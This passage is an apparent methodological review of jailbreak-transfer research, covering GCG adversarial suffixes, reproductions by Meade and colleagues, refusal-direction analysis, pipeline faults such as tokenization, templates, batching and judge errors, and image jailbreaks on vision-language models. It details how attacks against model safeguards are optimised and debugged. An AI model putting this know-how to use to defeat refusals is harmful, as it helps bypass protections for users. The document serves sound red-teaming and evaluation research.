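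$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) .$$

The program adds up the losses for 25 instructions to find one suffix that works for many requests, which the team called a "universal" suffix. It can also add up the losses of several source models.

A single GCG suffix worked on 98% of 100 held-out instructions for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GBDA, one of the weak older searches from the first section, scored 0% on Llama-2 in the same test. Its loss would have been a sign that the attack was at fault. In a related task where the model had to output an exact string, GBDA's loss on Llama-2 ended at 5.0 and GCG's at 0.3.

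GCG's own searches were sometimes weak too. When the team optimised a separate suffix for each instruction on Llama-2, only 56% worked, 28 points below the rate for the shared suffix. A search for one instruction could in principle find the shared suffix, so it should do at least as well. The two tests used different sets of instructions, but the gap suggests that many of the single-instruction searches got stuck.

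For the transfer test, the team sent 388 new instructions to five commercial models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain request to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna suffix (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
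| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's headline figures come from the last row, which counts an instruction as a success if any of the four suffixes works. For PaLM 2, the team also checked eight answers per attempt and accepted any success, so its 66.0% success rate is based on up to 32 answers per instruction. A single suffix worked much less often. On Claude 2, even four suffixes worked on only about 8 of the 388 instructions.

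Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models resisted the suffixes poorly because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, which would make Vicuna a partial copy of the GPT models. They noticed that transfer rose during the first half of a run and then declined, while the loss on the source models kept falling. They kept the suffix with the lowest loss, so they may have picked suffixes that transferred less well than earlier ones.

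### A mean of zero on three models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (later retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*), Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how far this result extends, using 13 open models. Six, from the Gemma, Llama2 and Starling families, had been trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other seven, including the Vicuna and Guanaco models, had not had safety training of this kind.

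The team used three sets of source models from the 2023 study: Vicuna-7B alone, Vicuna-7B with Vicuna-13B, and both Vicunas with two Guanaco models. They optimised three suffixes on each set and tested all nine on every target, with the same 25 instructions used in the optimisation. They classified the answers with Llama-Guard, a language model that labels them as harmful or harmless.

Their measure subtracts the harmful answers that a model gives anyway:

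$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\; \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without}}\right).$$

This matters for a model like Koala-7B, which answered 32% of the instructions harmfully without a suffix. If a suffix raised that to 52%, the ASR would be 52%, but the ΔASR would be only 20 points. The subtraction can also hide an effect. If a suffix made Koala answer eight instructions it had refused and refuse the eight it had answered, the ΔASR would be zero.

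The mean ΔASR was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. None of these three models gave a harmful answer without a suffix, so no suffix could have a negative ΔASR that offset a positive one. A mean of zero therefore means that Llama-Guard flagged none of the model's 225 answers (nine suffixes, 25 instructions each).

Suffixes from two of the three source sets did transfer to MPT-7B-Chat to some extent, and those from the two Vicuna-only sets transferred to Guanaco-7B. So, at least for those targets, the prompts were reaching the model and the judge could detect a success. Preference optimisation doesn't explain every failure, however, because the suffixes also failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had not been trained with it.

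### Repeating the published experiments

An appendix called "Verifying Implementation Correctness" describes two reproductions. In both, Meade and colleagues copied the original settings: suffixes of 20 tokens, 256 candidate replacements per position, 512 trial swaps per step and 500 steps. They generated up to 64 tokens per answer, always choosing the most likely next token. They judged the answers by the 2023 rule, which counts an answer as a success unless it contains a phrase from a list of typical refusals.

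The first reproduction covers the single-model results for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The team chose 25 instructions at random, optimised three suffixes on each model, and tested the suffixes on those 25 instructions and 100 others.

| Model and instructions | Original, one suffix | Best of three | Mean ± standard deviation | The three suffixes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, seen | 100.0% | 96.2% | 88.5 ± 13.3 | 96%, 96%, 73% |
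| Vicuna-7B, unseen | 98.0% | 93.3% | 75.8 ± 20.8 | 93%, 81%, 53% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, seen | 88.0% | 84.6% | 50.0 ± 30.0 | 85%, 35%, 31% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, unseen | 84.0% | 59.7% | 38.0 ± 19.8 | 60%, 33%, 21% |

The last column is not in the paper, but with three suffixes, the best result, the mean and the standard deviation determine all three values. On Llama-2's seen instructions, the best is 84.6% and the mean is 50.0%, so the other two add up to 65.4%. A standard deviation of 30.0 then puts them at about 35% and 31%. (This assumes the usual sample formula, which is the only one that fits the Vicuna figures.)

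The percentages don't quite match the description of the test. With 25 instructions, every rate should be a multiple of 4%, but 96.2% and 84.6% are 25 and 22 out of 26. With 100 instructions, every rate should be a whole percentage. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the comparison.

Meade and colleagues conclude that they closely matched the original result on Vicuna but acknowledge larger differences on Llama-2. This assessment is a little generous, because they compare the best of their three suffixes with a single suffix from the original study. On Llama-2, their suffixes worked on an average of 38% of the unseen instructions, less than half the original 84%.

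This doesn't show that their code was worse. If all four Llama-2 suffixes came from equally good searches, the original one would still do best a quarter of the time. But results that vary this much could also easily hide a bug that reduced the attack's success on Llama-2 by a third.

They attribute the Llama-2 differences to the random choice of 25 instructions. That could explain part of the gap with the original study, but not the gap between 85% and 31% within their own runs if all three suffixes used the same 25 instructions, as the description implies. The remaining explanation is chance in the search itself, since GCG picks its trial swaps at random and two runs can produce very different results.

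The second reproduction covers transfer. The team optimised three suffixes jointly on the two Vicuna and two Guanaco models, then ran them with 388 held-out instructions on four models that both studies had tested.

The reproduction also included runs without any suffix, which test the instructions, the prompt format and the judge separately from the search. Three of the four rates were within 3 points of the original, while Guanaco-7B's was 9.6 points off. The search can't have caused that difference, so something about the model or its setup probably changed.

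With the suffixes, all four rates were similar to the original results, and those for Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat were higher. MPT-7B-Chat was not a source model, but Guanaco-7B was, so Guanaco-7B's result isn't evidence of transfer.

The plotted rates in the original study are averages over the suffixes according to the caption, but the best of three according to the text. For the Llama-2 suffixes above, the average and the best of three differ by 22 points, so a close match on this plot is weaker evidence of a successful reproduction.

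### From the reproduction to the transfer test

The reproductions make it very unlikely that a coding error stops GCG from working at all, but the main experiments differed from them in several ways.

| | Reproductions | Main transfer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | random choice from the AdvBench collection, with held-out tests | 25 from a curated subset of 50, also used for testing |
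| Judge | list of refusal phrases | Llama-Guard |
| Length of search | 500 steps | up to 24 hours, stopping early at a low loss |
| Targets | models from the 2023 study | 13 models, including Gemma and Starling |

The team had good reasons for the first two changes. AdvBench is repetitive (25 of its instructions mention bombs), so a held-out instruction often resembles one the search has already used. The curated subset removes much of that overlap.

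The list of refusal phrases causes errors in both directions. It includes the word "illegal", so a harmful answer containing that word counts as a refusal. It can also miss evasions. In one of the paper's examples, Starling-7B-β is asked for advice on shoplifting, seems to agree at first, and then gives tips on how to avoid theft. The printed part of the answer contains none of the listed phrases, so the rule would score it as a success.

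The new judge could still have missed some successes. For consistency with the 2023 study, Meade and colleagues also scored the main experiments with the phrase list. With it, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on results from commercial models, because the companies may have patched them. Zou and colleagues had shared their findings with the companies before publication and expected their published examples to stop working.

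New targets are a bigger concern, since the reproductions didn't include Gemma or Starling. The paper does contain positive controls for both. In one of its examples, a suffix optimised on Gemma-7B worked on that model, and some suffixes optimised directly on Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β also worked. GCG could therefore jailbreak all three targets with a mean of zero in this setup. These controls don't test whether a suffix transfers between models with different tokenizers, which the next section covers.

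The choice of suffix also limits the result. The team kept the suffix with the lowest loss, as the original study did, even though that study had seen transfer decline late in a run. Testing suffixes from several points in each run, as the image researchers recommend, would have made the zero transfer rates more convincing.

### Suffixes that failed on their own models

The Vicuna and Guanaco suffixes came from models that are fairly easy to attack, so Meade and colleagues also tried sources that are harder to attack. They optimised three suffixes on each of the six preference-trained models and three on each of three pairs. No source produced suffixes that transferred consistently, and suffixes optimised without either Llama2 model did not work on the Llama2 models.

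Many of these suffixes had never worked, even on the models they were optimised on. Of the three optimised on Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat together, two got no harmful answer from either model, so the transfer rate from this pair depends on one suffix.

Llama2-13B-Chat alone was no better as a source. Its three suffixes had a mean ΔASR of 4.0 points on the model itself, and the paper says that two of them had made no progress after 24 hours. If so, the third must account for the whole average, with a ΔASR of 12 points, or 3 of the 25 instructions. Only three of the 75 attempts had therefore worked on the source, yet the paper presents the failure of these suffixes on Llama2-7B-Chat as a surprising lack of transfer within a family. Even if a quarter of working attacks transferred, the chance that all three would fail is 0.75³, or 42%.

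The opposite direction, from Llama2-7B-Chat to Llama2-13B-Chat, is a better test because suffixes from the 7B model worked on that model in the reproduction, for 31% to 85% of the seen instructions.

Meade and colleagues interpret the failures on the source models as evidence that preference-trained models are extremely robust. Unfinished searches would also look like this, and they list as a limitation that some searches didn't converge within 24 hours. The original study reached a success rate of 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Beyer and colleagues found that GCG also worked on a newer Llama chat model. Meade and colleagues reply that 24 hours is more computation than an average attacker has. This is a reasonable point about practical risk, but it doesn't help to decide whether two models share a weakness.

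The simplest remedy is to report transfer only for suffixes that worked on the source model, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) does in a test covered later.

One comparison in the 2024 paper avoids the problem. The team built DistilLlama2-7B by fine-tuning the base version of Llama2-7B on conversations that included answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. It refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the chat model, but GCG jailbroke it within the first few steps. The team tried suffixes from 21 sources, including DistilLlama2-7B, on Llama2-7B-Chat, and even those from the best source almost never transferred.

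Here the source attack worked and the two models were closely related. The result also bears on the suspicion that GCG suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was a partial copy of it. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this by making similar copies of other models, and attacking DistilLlama2-7B comes close to that test. If copying were enough for transfer, its suffixes should have worked on Llama2-7B-Chat. The evidence is still mixed, because Zou and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on a model trained on Claude's answers transferred better to commercial models, on average, than suffixes from their other sources. The DistilLlama2-7B result also comes from only one copy and three suffixes.

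### What the two teams disagree about

The 2023 paper uses "universal" for one suffix that works on many requests, while the 2024 paper by Meade and colleagues uses it for one suffix that works on many models. This difference explains part of the apparent contradiction between the 2023 title and the first title of the 2024 paper. On AdvBench and four other collections, Meade and colleagues found that suffixes do generalise to new requests, at least on models without preference optimisation.

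They claim only that GCG does not *reliably* find suffixes that transfer *consistently* between models. They call a method reliable if it finds good suffixes in most of its runs, and a suffix consistent if it transfers from one source to most other models. They say that their results don't contradict the original numbers and that they aren't claiming no suffix can transfer to preference-trained models.

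Failed source attacks are good evidence that the method doesn't reliably produce transfer, since a method that often fails on its own source model can't do so. They are only weak evidence that preference-trained models have no weakness in common. A reader who remembers only the zero transfer rates could easily confuse the two claims.

The 2023 paper calls transfer "pervasive" among the models tested, but it reports a 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 and doesn't claim that suffixes transfer to every model. Both sets of results are consistent with some suffixes transferring to some models and the outcome of any one run being hard to predict.

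### Why one suffix transfers and another doesn't

GCG's developers do not seem to have published a direct reply. The closest is *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), including GCG co-developer Zico Kolter. They treat transfer as "empirically well-established" and study what predicts it.

Their experiment is much larger than the earlier ones. They ran GCG with 100 random seeds on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models: Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and two newer small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels 98.65% of the time.

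Most of the analysis concerns transfer between requests on one model. Across 990,000 combinations per model, suffixes transferred better between similar requests, but similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation. A statistical model that also allowed for differences between individual requests and suffixes explained 61% to 79%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which request and suffix the researcher tests, and three suffixes per source is a small sample.

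Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others, so filtering out every suffix that failed on the source model could discard a few attacks that would have transferred. This is a reason to report the transfer rate both with and without the filter.

Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to attack, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama 3.2. If this pattern holds more widely, the 2024 study has a gap, because its searches on hard models often failed and most of its working suffixes came from easy models, which may be poor sources for attacks on hard ones.

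Ball and colleagues found better predictors inside the models. Earlier work had identified a "refusal direction" in a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt). It is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. For a prompt with activation $a$ before the suffix and $a'$ after it, and a refusal direction $v$, they define the suffix push as

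$$\Delta = \langle a, v \rangle - \langle a', v \rangle ,$$

which is large when the suffix moves the model away from refusal. They also measure how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to $v$. Suppose there are only two dimensions, $v$ is (1, 0), and the suffix moves the activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5). The push is 3 and the sideways shift is 4. Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, while the sideways shift mattered less and its effect varied between models. Requests that activated the refusal direction less strongly to begin with were also easier targets.

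These are correlations across many suffixes, so a large push doesn't guarantee success. But measuring the push could help someone who gets a transfer rate of zero on an open model, because it can vary even when every answer is a refusal. If a suffix moves the target's activations well away from refusal, but not far enough to change the answer, it has at least affected the model. If the push is large on the source but close to zero on the target, the suffix either has no effect on the target or was damaged before reaching it, and the researcher should compare the exact tokens each model received.

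## Text attacks: when the tested text is not the optimised text

A text attack optimises a list of token IDs, but a chat service accepts only text. After the search, software decodes the tokens into text, wraps the text in a chat template, splits it into tokens again, generates an answer and passes it to a judge. A fault in any of these steps can change the success rate even if the search worked.

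In *AdversariaLLM*, Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults in existing attack toolkits and built a corrected toolkit with 12 attacks and 13 judges. Tim Beyer also led *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, the position paper on evaluation errors that the first section drew on.

Some disagreement between implementations is normal. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rewrite 30 published attacks and compared the success rates with the published ones. The differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, with an average size of 5.7. These gaps are too small to reduce a strong attack's success rate to zero. But the system looked for further bugs only when an attack fell more than 10 points below its published rate, and kept a repair only if the success rate didn't drop. Attacks that did suspiciously well didn't get this check, and a researcher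 who debugs only disappointing results has the same bias.

| Fault | Likely effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The text re-encodes to different tokens | source success too high, transfer too low | compare the token lists and recompute the loss from the text |
| The template or goal output is wrong | source success and transfer too low | compare the goal output with a real answer, token by token |
| Rounding or padding changes the answer | small errors in both directions, large ones if the padding is wrong | rerun some prompts one at a time |
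| The target gets fewer attempts | transfer too low | allow both models the same number of answers |
| The answer stops too early | false successes or false failures, depending on the judge | record why each answer ended |
| The judge is wrong | false successes or false failures, depending on the judge | read a sample of answers |

### Tokens that change on the way through text

A word can often be built from tokens in more than one way. "Unable" could be "un" followed by "able", but a tokenizer that has a single token for "unable" will normally use that one. The search swaps token numbers directly, without using the tokenizer, so it can produce "un" followed by "able", a sequence that no typed text produces. When the researcher sends the finished suffix as text, the model receives the single token for "unable" instead, and the attack may stop working.

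GCG implementations usually guard against this by decoding each candidate suffix, encoding it again and discarding it if the tokens have changed. In a test with 3,000 runs and 750,000 candidates, the filter in nanoGCG, a widely used implementation, discarded 54.7% of them. But this filter checks the suffix without the surrounding text. If the prompt ends in "un" and the suffix starts with "able", the suffix can pass even though the tokenizer may merge the two pieces when it encodes the full prompt. *AdversariaLLM* catches these merges by encoding the whole conversation at once, and it discarded 56.4%.

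The extra 1.7 points affected 94% of the runs, but each run had 250 candidates on average, so even a rare fault would appear in nearly every run. A transfer test depends on the suffix the search finally chooses. If that suffix is typical of the candidates that passed the old filter, the chance that it is unreachable is 1.7/45.3, or about 4%. In the worst cases the team found, it was 15%. Beyer and colleagues also found that a stricter filter lowered GCG's success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 78% to 77%. Merges at the boundary are therefore unlikely to explain a transfer rate of zero, but a program with no filter could easily produce one.

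The fault is easiest to miss when the researcher tests the source model with token IDs and the target with text. The source result then includes attacks whose token sequences no typed text would produce, and these may fail on the target however similar the models are.

Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, so the target model may receive a different token sequence even when the code is correct. This is a real obstacle to transfer, because an attacker would face it too. It is a bug only if the program passes the source model's token IDs directly to the target, where the same IDs stand for other pieces of text.

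A researcher can check a finished attack by decoding it to text, sending the text to the source model through the code that normally serves the target, and comparing the resulting token list with the last one from the search. The loss recomputed from the text should also match the final loss from the search. For example, if the goal output has ten tokens and the search ended with an average loss of 0.1 per token, the model gives the whole goal output a probability of $e^{-1}$, or 37%. If the average loss recomputed from the text is 0.8, the probability is $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%, and converting the attack to text has broken it. *AdversariaLLM* saves the token IDs, loss and answers for every step, so another researcher can make this comparison later.

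### Templates and an invisible first token

A chat template is the fixed text and control markers that a program puts around the system message, the user's prompt and the answer. *AdversariaLLM* reports that some models on Hugging Face came with templates that differed from the developers' own. Others had wrong end-of-turn tokens, or length settings that cut long inputs in the wrong place. Some templates also insert the current date, so a test repeated a week later sends a slightly different prompt.

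Most of the variation between the six GCG configurations in the first section comes from the system message. With Meta's template, success was 77% with a system message and 47% without one. Switching to Hugging Face's template gave 85%, and storing the model's weights as 8-bit integers gave 71%. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the standard error of a difference is about 6 points, and only the effect of removing the system message is clearly distinguishable from noise. Beyer and colleagues attribute a 14-point drop to the 8-bit weights, but they compare 71% with 85%, and those two configurations also use different templates. With Meta's template in both, the drop is 6 points.

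The whitespace error from the first section is better established. Llama 2 begins every answer with a whitespace token that the tokenizer doesn't add to the goal output. After 250 steps, GCG had succeeded on 63% of 100 requests when the goal output lacked the token and 91% when it included it, counting a request as broken if the suffix from any step worked. *AdversariaLLM* also reports a gain of up to 28% from corrected tokenisation, but it used the same attack and model, so this gain is probably largely the same effect and not independent confirmation.

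The correct version quickly reached less than half the loss of the faulty one. But a researcher who has only the faulty version can't make that comparison, and the faulty version's loss curve looks like that of a slow but normal search. A better check is to ask the model a harmless question and compare the first tokens of its answer with those of the target output. The comparison must use token IDs, not printed text.

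A goal output can also be correctly aligned but unnatural for the model. Beyer and colleagues took the stock phrase of agreement that most attacks aim for, adapted it to a request for a blog post about a software library, and measured its loss on various models. The request was harmless and gave no grounds for refusal, but the losses still differed widely. Several models with extra safety training had extremely high losses, probably because their training had discouraged similar phrases. An attack that aims for this phrase may fail on such a model even if the model would comply in other words. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, fits this pattern. It is fairly resistant to other attacks that aim for the stock phrase, but PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt, still works on it.

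### Rounding and batching

Most attack evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely next token. This would give the same answer every time without rounding error, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20. FP16, also 16-bit, has steps of about 0.016 in that range and keeps them distinct. After one token changes, the rest of the answer can change too, because each token depends on the ones before it.

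In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different answers from the same model, prompt and hardware by switching between these two formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) covers 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Greedy answers varied across these combinations, but using 32-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation.

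Batching can do more damage. A program that processes several prompts together pads them to equal length, and the model should ignore the padding. The *AdversariaLLM* team generated answers in batches and one at a time, and counted how many tokens matched before the two versions diverged. With the standard Hugging Face function, the average was 7.5 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.45 for R2D2. The team's own function raised these to 53 and 110, though it did slightly worse than the standard one on Phi-3. (They also write that their 256-token answers for Llama-3.1-8B matched 71% of the time. If whole answers of that length had matched so often, the average would be at least 182 tokens, so the two figures must measure different things.)

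A chat model usually shows in its first few words whether it will refuse, so a difference after 50 tokens rarely matters. On R2D2, the answers often differed from the first token, which could turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. Ordinary rounding can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied, but there is no reason to expect it to favour refusals. It can therefore shift a success rate by a few points but is unlikely to reduce a strong attack to zero. A padding error could do so, because it may affect every answer in a batch. Rerunning a few prompts one at a time would reveal it.

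### Unequal numbers of attempts

Some evaluations test only the final suffix with one greedy answer, while others test the suffix from every step or sample many answers and count any success. If each answer succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ answers is

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

If each answer independently has a $p$ = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one answer and about 60% with 90. A researcher who samples 90 answers from the source model but only one from the target could therefore report about 60% source success and almost no transfer, even if the attack works equally well on both models.

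Repeated sampling can produce successes even without an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2. With one answer per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100 answers per request, the strictest judge found at least one success for half the requests, and an informal manual reading gave about 42%. The no-attack baseline therefore needs as many attempts per request as the attack.

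### Answers that stop too early

In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to build a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, repeated the attack and read the full answers. Most were vague or incoherent, and the ones they printed contained nothing a person could act on. The shortened answer had looked like a success because readers couldn't see the rest.

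A length limit can also hide a success. StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built, uses a language model to decide whether the answer is a refusal ($r$ = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and to rate from 1 to 5 how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is. The score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8} ,$$

and later studies usually count anything above 0.5 as a success. Suppose a full answer gets 4 for specificity and 5 for persuasiveness, so it scores 0.875. If the program cuts it off after a polite introduction, the ratings might be 1 and 3, and the score falls to 0.25. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would still count the introduction as a success.

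Beyer and colleagues recommend letting the model finish and judging the whole answer. If that takes too much compute, the program can at least record whether each answer ended naturally or hit the length limit.

### What the judge counts

To compare judges with people, Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 answers to 17 attacks from four models. Five annotators rated how harmful the answers were, and the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Few of the attacks worked on the first three models, so the team added a fourth, Dolphin, which had its safety training removed, to ensure the set contained harmful answers. A researcher who finds a transfer rate of zero can use the same kind of positive control to check the judge.

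| Judge | Average score minus human score | Average error on answers that people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.372 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.761 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT, with a rubric | +0.012 | 0.196 |

The phrase list greatly overstates attack success because it counts every answer that isn't an explicit refusal. The moderation filter understates success, since its average error of 0.761 on the harmful answers suggests that it missed most of them. A zero from this filter would therefore be weak evidence that an attack had failed.

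Souly and colleagues also found that many attacks make a model less capable. The attacks that most often prevented refusals tended to lower the quality of answers from Dolphin, which would have answered without them. If a suffix stops the target from refusing but also makes its answer useless, StrongREJECT records a failed transfer, while the phrase list records a success. StrongREJECT is the better measure of danger, but its zero may be misleading when a researcher is testing whether two models share a weakness in their refusals. In that case, the researcher should report refusals separately.

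Nguyen and colleagues found at least strong signs of both kinds of error when they tested eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each. Translating the requests into less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to a phrase list, but in only 4 according to a language model using StrongREJECT's criteria. They read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

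For DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story, a classifier trained on human preferences found no successes in 150 cases, while the StrongREJECT-style judge found 56. The attack produced only one answer per case, so both judges scored the same answers. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was more accurate, but the classifier's zero alone would have made the attack look completely ineffective.

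### Judges can favour one model over another

A transfer test compares two models, so a judge that treats their writing styles differently can create or hide a gap in their success rates. Beyer and colleagues scored 5.27 million answers from 25 models with both HarmBench's classifier and a version of StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates, as expected, but the difference varied by up to 24% between models and 25% between attacks. If the judge scores the target's style more strictly than the source's, part of an apparent failure to transfer comes from the judge.

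They also reanalysed a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to an automatic judge, o1 resisted about 87.5% of the attacks and Claude 78.9%. When people checked the answers, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

An answer's style can mislead a judge, which might well produce false zeros. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. The models chose the safer of two sources rather than scoring a single answer, but a judge scoring one answer might also mistake a harmful answer that opens with an apology for a refusal.

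### Which answers to read by hand

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. The choice of answers depends on the suspected error. To find false successes, the researcher should read answers that the judge accepted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that of 6,642 answers StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, people rated only 1,437 as harmful. (The paper gives 78% as the harmful share, but its counts show that 78% were harmless.) This is compatible with the small bias measured in StrongREJECT's own test, because one of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives even a rare error many chances to occur.

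When the transfer rate is zero, there are no accepted answers to read, so the researcher has to sample the rejected ones, most of which are plain refusals. It helps to start with any that don't open with a refusal, that hit the length limit, or that a second judge accepts, and then add a random sample in case both judges miss the same successes. Each answer should appear next to the exact text and tokens that the target received. If the answers respond to a garbled or incomplete prompt, the error is in how the prompt was delivered, and a better judge won't fix it.

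## Image jailbreaks between vision-language models: testing transfer at increasing similarity

A transfer rate of zero between unrelated models is more convincing if the same attack does transfer between related ones. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) first found zero transfer, then tested targets increasingly similar to the source model until the attack began to transfer.

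A vision-language model (VLM) takes a picture and a text prompt and answers in text. The ones in this study have three parts. A vision backbone turns the picture into lists of numbers, a language model writes the answer, and a small network called the connector translates between the two. An image jailbreak is a picture that gets such a model to answer harmful requests. The team looked for single pictures that work with many different requests, by minimising

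$$L(\text{image}) = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n} \log p_m(y_n \mid x_n, \text{image}) ,$$

where $x_n$ is a harmful request, $y_n$ is a harmful answer to it, and $m$ runs over the source models. This is essentially GCG's loss, with pixels in place of a suffix. There seems to have been no perturbation budget, and it made no difference whether the search started from noise or from a photograph.

### Success on every source model and no other

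The team had more than 40 VLMs, 18 of which they had built themselves, and attacked 30 of them one at a time. Every image worked on its source model and took fewer than 500 search steps to find, whether or not the language model had been safety-trained. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared a vision backbone or a language model with the source.

They then optimised one image on eight models at once, and did this for three different groups. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, including on requests that the search had not used, but on none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and reached the same loss. Running the search for much longer made no difference, although targeted attacks on image classifiers had needed long runs before they transferred well.

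The judge, Claude 3 Opus, rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful, and useful to the person asking). The team rescaled a rating of $r$ to $(r-1)/4$, so a score of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5, not that 87.5% of the answers were harmful. They had also tried two standard classifiers, LlamaGuard 2 and HarmBench's, but dropped them because the verdicts often differed from their own reading of the answers.

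The other measure was the loss on the target model, computed with held-out requests. It needs no judge, so a judge's errors in reading some models' answers can't distort it. It would miss compliance worded very differently from the expected answer, but the judge should catch that.

These zeros already have better support than most in the earlier cases. The search converged, and the attacks worked on the source models. Thirty of the models each served as a source, which confirmed that the code could deliver an image to each of them and recognise a success. All 30 were also easy to jailbreak directly, so strong safeguards on the target can't explain the failures.

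### Moving the target closer

The team next tested pairs of models where transfer seemed more likely. They took four VLMs that started with the same vision backbone, language model and randomly initialised connector. One, the source, was trained on a single dataset of questions about images, and the other three on that dataset plus one or two more. An image optimised on the source scored about 87.5% there and raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. If the source also started near 15%, the other models gained between a third and two thirds as much as it did.

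In another test, the team optimised an image on a model after one epoch (one pass through the training data), then tried it on the same model after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs. The effect faded as training went on. After three epochs the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% with no attack. The team mention elsewhere that results on many of their VLMs vary by about 10 points through random sampling alone, so there may have been no transfer left by then.

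Some developers train a VLM in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector and the language model together, while others train both together in one stage. A third pair of models started out identical and differed only in this respect. Surprisingly, an image optimised on the one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage model.

Finally, they pooled these nine models, attacked one, two or eight of them, and tested transfer to a model they had left out. Transfer improved with each increase in the number of models attacked, and with eight the target's score came close to the ceiling. The two-stage model was again the exception, as even attacking eight closely related models produced no transfer to it.

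| Source | Target | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| one VLM, or a group of eight | unrelated VLM | varies | little or no change |
| one VLM | same start, extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| one VLM after 1 epoch | same VLM after 3 epochs | about 30% | about 40% |
| one-stage VLM | same start, two-stage training | varies | no transfer |
| eight close relatives | most of the nine VLMs | varies | near the ceiling |
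| eight close relatives | the two-stage VLM | varies | no transfer |

### What the graded result adds

A fault that damaged every image on its way to the target, or a judge that couldn't detect success, would also have spoiled the tests on close relatives. The partial results are especially useful because they show that the test can detect an effect well short of full success, which a single within-family baseline near 100% couldn't have shown. A moderate amount of transfer to unrelated models would therefore probably have been visible.

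The control has two gaps. The four models with different training data all used the same vision backbone, so the code prepared their images in the same way. A mistake in resizing or colour scaling for another backbone would not have shown up, although the successful direct attacks on models with other backbones make such a mistake unlikely. The plotted zeros also come from AdvBench requests, while the results for extra training data and for groups of related models come from a larger set that the team generated. The team found no transfer with either set in the single-model attacks, so this difference probably doesn't matter.

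A bigger limitation is that the control tests the measurement much better than it tests the search. It shows that this search finds images that work on near neighbours, but not that it would find images that work more widely, if such images exist. Every run used the Adam optimiser and the same type of loss, and the paper describes nothing like the random resizing that targeted attacks on classifiers had needed. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their findings "might have been significantly different" with another optimisation method, and stress that they don't claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

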